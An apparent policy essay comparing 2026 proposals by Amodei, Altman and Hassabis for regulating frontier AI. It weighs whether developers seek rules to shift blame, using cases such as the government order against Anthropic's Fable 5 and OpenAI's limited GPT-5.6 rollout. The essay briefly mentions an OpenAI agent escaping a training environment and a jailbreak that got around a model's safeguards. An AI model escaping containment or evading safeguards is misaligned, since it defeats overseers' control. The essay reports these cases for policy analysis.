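Amodei published his plan on June 10. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that he had previously asked for little more than transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have required a lot of pointless work and missed the worst risks. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

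Under this plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism.

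Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying proposals, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The rules would apply only to companies that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer that wanted common rules would prefer to include the spending test, because it would also cover a well-funded company with no customers. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. A fine of 1% of revenue would cost Anthropic $650 million at its August revenue rate, more than 200 times the largest fine under the new Illinois law.

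At the G7 summit in June, Altman told leaders, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). He added that technologists had no "special wisdom about humanity." In the *Financial Times* on July 1, he proposed a US-led international forum. It would set standards, analyze risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). One of the examples he drew on was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can examine physical plants, but outsiders can see very little of how a company trains a model.

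Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman also told the G7, "No single lab should be making the decisions." That would rule out one company deciding for everyone, but not several companies deciding together. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the companies' proposal at the summit as a request for governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them. On that reading, the companies wanted a role in government oversight as much as they wanted governments to take decisions off their hands.

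Two weeks later, Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers under the SEC's supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. Developers would at first voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

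Hassabis expected testing to bring companies prestige by marking their models as important. Fortune (2026) lists the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box among his supporters. Companies can easily support a plan that starts with voluntary tests and offers them prestige, whatever their motives.

The following table compares these plans with the two from November.

| Plan | Who has the final say | Evidence | Who answers for an error |
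|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The federal government, which can block a release | Third-party tests for four dangers | The company, through fines tied to revenue |
| Altman, July | An international forum, with unclear powers | Common standards and expert analysis | Unclear, though rule-breakers could lose access to models and markets |
| Hassabis, July | The company at first, later the standards body | Tests up to 30 days before release | Unclear |
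| Amodei, November | The federal government, which can block training or a release | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | The company, which stays liable |
| Altman and Brockman, November | "Society" for the overall limit, with nobody named to enforce it | A capability score and proof of safeguards | Unclear |

Amodei's June plan lets the government stop a release but doesn't clearly require an official to approve one. Similarly, the 1938 drug law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Under Amodei's plan, a developer whose model caused a disaster could say only that the government had chosen not to intervene. Under the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer would have a better defense because its model would have passed an official test, though the industry's funding of the tests would weaken that defense.

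Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A company risks little by supporting a law that nobody expects to pass. The New Republic compared the AI companies to oil producers that endorsed a global carbon tax when there was no practical way to introduce one, while lobbying against laws they disliked. The magazine acknowledged that some of the producers' plans were plausible and that Amodei may believe his own warnings. The comparison fits Altman's forum best, because the forum would need many governments to agree. It fits Anthropic's June plan less well, because Congress could have passed something like it. But the weaker bill Anthropic circulated in October makes the comparison harder to dismiss.

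### What changed by November

Amodei's second plan would give the government more power than the first, because officials could block a model's training as well as its release. The power to block training matters because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Amodei still left some decisions to developers. In the November essay, he wrote that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build it safely. A company that wanted to avoid blame would have little reason to say that the outcome depends on its own choices.

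Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on AI's abilities should loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower score.

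If developers seek regulation to displace blame, they would want an official number like this. But perplexity measures ability, not danger, and two models with the same score could have very different safeguards. OpenAI therefore also wanted developers to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

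Without an official to set the limit or check the safeguards, a developer would have nobody to share the blame with. If Altman and Brockman mainly wanted to shift blame, they left out the official who would be most useful for that. Their post supports the common-rules explanation somewhat better, since they argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But rules without inspection would not reassure those companies either. The official may be missing simply because Altman and Brockman published an early version of the idea.

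OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that society decide how far AI should surpass people, while companies continue to decide how to build it. It doesn't ask a government to take over AI development. It says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

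Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9, the day before Amodei's first essay. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defense. On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

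Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He already knew about Mythos because large banks were planning to use it. Amodei had described a very different process two days earlier, with third-party tests and protections against arbitrary decisions.

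Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested several other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every one could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models for such small faults would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

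If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid blame, it could have accepted the order quietly, since nobody could blame it for an attack by a model that was no longer available. Instead, it publicly insisted that Fable was safe, a statement that the victims of any later attack could have quoted in court. This is evidence against blame displacement, but not very strong, because lost sales gave Anthropic another reason to object.

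Even a company that cared only about blame would have rejected the standard behind the order. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Suppose a regulator blocked every model with a minor jailbreak, so that the chance of a blocked release (q) was 99%. Even if the regulator took all the blame for the models it allowed, the company in the earlier example could expect 0.01 × 100 − 10 = −9, compared with 60 if it decided alone. A company could therefore object to this order and still want a regulator to take the blame under a different standard.

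Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a *Politico* report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Customers could have blamed Anthropic for a voluntary withdrawal, whereas under an order the company could apologize and explain that it had no choice. But Anthropic had just declared the model safe, so it had an obvious reason to refuse even if it wasn't worried about angering customers.

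The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic made security commitments, promising officials early access to important new models, staff to help with the tests and computing power for research. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

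After disputing the government's judgment of Fable, Anthropic defended itself by reporting that the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." This is the closest Anthropic came to using the government to shield itself from blame. If Fable had later helped someone attack a hospital, the company could have repeated the testers' opinion, although the same government had judged Fable too dangerous for foreigners to use.

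Anthropic also began writing a standard for officials to apply. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. Officials had acted without an agreed standard, and the companies set out to draft one, much as Facebook had to invent a penalty for Trump after the Oversight Board found no rule to apply. A shared scale would make future orders more predictable. It would also help a company defend a decision not to withdraw a model with a low-scoring fault.

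Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make peace with the government. Bove notes that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might have paid less for a company whose products the government could quickly shut down.

### The approval that the White House denied giving

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organizations got access on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

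OpenAI's own rules did not require this restriction. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The company had also spent 700,000 hours of computer chip time searching for weaknesses in its own defenses.

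OpenAI did not fight the government's request to start with a limited preview. Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model." OpenAI told customers that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, and that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default." Customers who were annoyed about waiting could therefore blame the government. But the explanation was true, and OpenAI would probably have given it whether or not it wanted to avoid blame.

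On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide release of OpenAI's model. A White House official disputed this in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that all the testing was voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory federal licensing. But in June another source had told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

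The White House had a legal reason for its denial, because admitting to a licensing system would have contradicted Trump's order. The denial also fits the theory that officials avoid blame as companies do. If someone had later used GPT-5.6 to shut down a power grid, the White House could have pointed out that it had never approved the release, and OpenAI could have replied that CAISI had tested the model for weeks. The public would then have had to decide which of them was responsible.

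In the earlier model, an informal system like this lets the government delay or block a release but leaves the company with nearly all the blame. In the example, a company under this system would do better to decide alone. A developer trying to shift blame would want to replace the system with a law that required an official to sign each approval. Others would want such a law too, because anyone investing billions of dollars in a model would like to know the rules in advance.

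Roytburg and Nolan also cite Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who argued that the United States had an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules." Other critics worried that, without published criteria or appeals, officials could favor some companies over others. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process. By September, when the government reviewed Astra, Altman was calling the voluntary review a "productive process" in an onstage interview with Lutnick, Axios reported. His praise suggests he had become more comfortable with official review, or at least more willing to endorse it in that setting.

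### Who sets the limits on military use

In the dispute over Fable, the government wanted Anthropic to stop something the company considered safe. Bove reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, which the company considered dangerous. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for classified networks.

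The dispute gave Anthropic an unusually good chance to displace blame. If it had accepted the department's terms, commanders and government lawyers would have decided how to use Claude. After a mistaken killing or an illegal search, the company could have said that the decision belonged to elected leaders and their officials. Instead it kept its own limits and lost a customer. This is stronger evidence against blame displacement than anything Amodei wrote in an essay, because the refusal was expensive and the department was willing to take over the decision.

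A company that feared blame might still have refused. People can be angry with the maker of a weapon as well as the soldier who uses it, and many of Anthropic's employees and customers might not have accepted the excuse that the government had made the decision. Staying out of the work would protect the company better than handing over the decision. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to pass difficult decisions to the government than against the idea that it wanted to avoid blame in general.

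In his June essay, Amodei gave reasons to doubt that existing law was enough. The US government can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk. Amodei argued that AI could use this data to work out the most private details of every citizen's life, a use lawmakers had not anticipated. He also feared that a fully automated army would follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He asked for laws to stop the bulk use of purchased data, ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and make the use of such weapons accountable to courts, legislators and senior human commanders. He accepted that democracies might need these weapons against foreign enemies, as Ukraine might against Russia.

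Amodei wanted the law to set these limits eventually. His argument also supports a company's right to set its own limits until then, since some uses may be lawful only because nobody foresaw them. Altman's remarks to the G7 suggest instead that an AI company has little standing to forbid what a democratic government permits, if citizens make the rules and technologists have no special wisdom about humanity. His principle would justify the Pentagon contract, though he wasn't discussing it.

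Each position has a serious weakness. If the law doesn't cover a new kind of surveillance, deferring to the law in practice leaves the decision to the officials who want to use it. But if Anthropic decides, the public cannot vote it out, as Amodei admitted when he told CBS that nobody had elected him. He wrote in June that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needed checks.

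Anthropic's positions in the two disputes are easier to reconcile if both the government and the company should have a veto. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and a company to be able to refuse a dangerous use. Suppose the government and the company would each wrongly allow 20% of dangerous uses, and their mistakes were independent. If both had to agree, they would allow only 4%. But they would also block more harmless uses. If each wrongly refused 10% of those, together they would block 19%.

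When a company and the government must both agree before anything goes ahead, the company gains little protection from blame, because it has approved every decision. A company that wanted to escape responsibility would not choose this arrangement. OpenAI's contract fits blame displacement better, since it seems to leave more decisions about use to the government. But the contract was also valuable, and it pleased an administration that had just punished OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI had enough reasons to sign it even if avoiding blame was not a motive.

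### Responsibility that companies took on voluntarily

Some of the developers' voluntary steps made them more responsible for what happened. Anthropic, for example, has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September. They can witness what the company does but do not approve its releases, so Anthropic has no official decision to cite if something goes wrong. A company whose main aim was to avoid blame would have sought official approval of its releases and avoided having witnesses.

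Anthropic also delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. He said the delay was not a response to a specific security incident. If a competitor gained customers during the delay of six weeks or more, Anthropic's investors could blame only Anthropic.

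Anthropic adopted a weaker version of another rule it wanted for everyone. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei suggested that Congress require 60 to 90 days. Competition explains this gap well, since Anthropic's competitors would not have to wait too. Blame displacement doesn't explain why Anthropic would wait at all when there is no official to thank or blame for the wait.

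OpenAI said that its pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost." The pause is weaker evidence of a willingness to accept responsibility than Anthropic's delay, which no such incident prompted, because OpenAI would have faced far more blame if it had continued and another agent had escaped. Still, both companies publicized their restraint, and a reputation for caution helps a company that expects to need forgiveness later.

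On September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to "self-police," according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. If the developers had hoped to pass responsibility to the government, they got nearly the opposite, because after a disaster the administration could accuse them of breaking their promise to police themselves. But the government had already taken a rival's models off the market, and few companies would turn down a White House invitation after that, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they wanted.

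### Keeping the onus on companies

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. In her view, a technically capable agency should examine what companies build and how they test it, but the companies should remain responsible for making sure they are not taking unreasonable risks. She considers both outside audits and legal liability necessary.

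Toner also doubts that a release is the best time to check a model. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so they will press testers and officials to hurry. A company can also misuse a dangerous model, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. She suggested that outsiders regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. These assessments would have covered an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, which a system of approving public releases would have missed.

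With quarterly assessments, a developer could finish a model the day after one assessment and use it for almost three months before the next. Models improve quickly enough for that delay to matter, which is a reason to prefer permanent evaluators.

For a developer trying to shift blame, the main drawback of Toner's approach is that no official would ever approve a release. An assessor might find nothing wrong, but the company would still have to decide whether to release the model and defend that decision in court if it went badly. Hassabis's plan would eventually let a developer cite a passing grade for the model that caused the harm. Amodei's November plan is closer to Toner's because it combines continuous outside access with continued liability, but it also gives the government the power to block models, and officials could later be criticized for not using that power.
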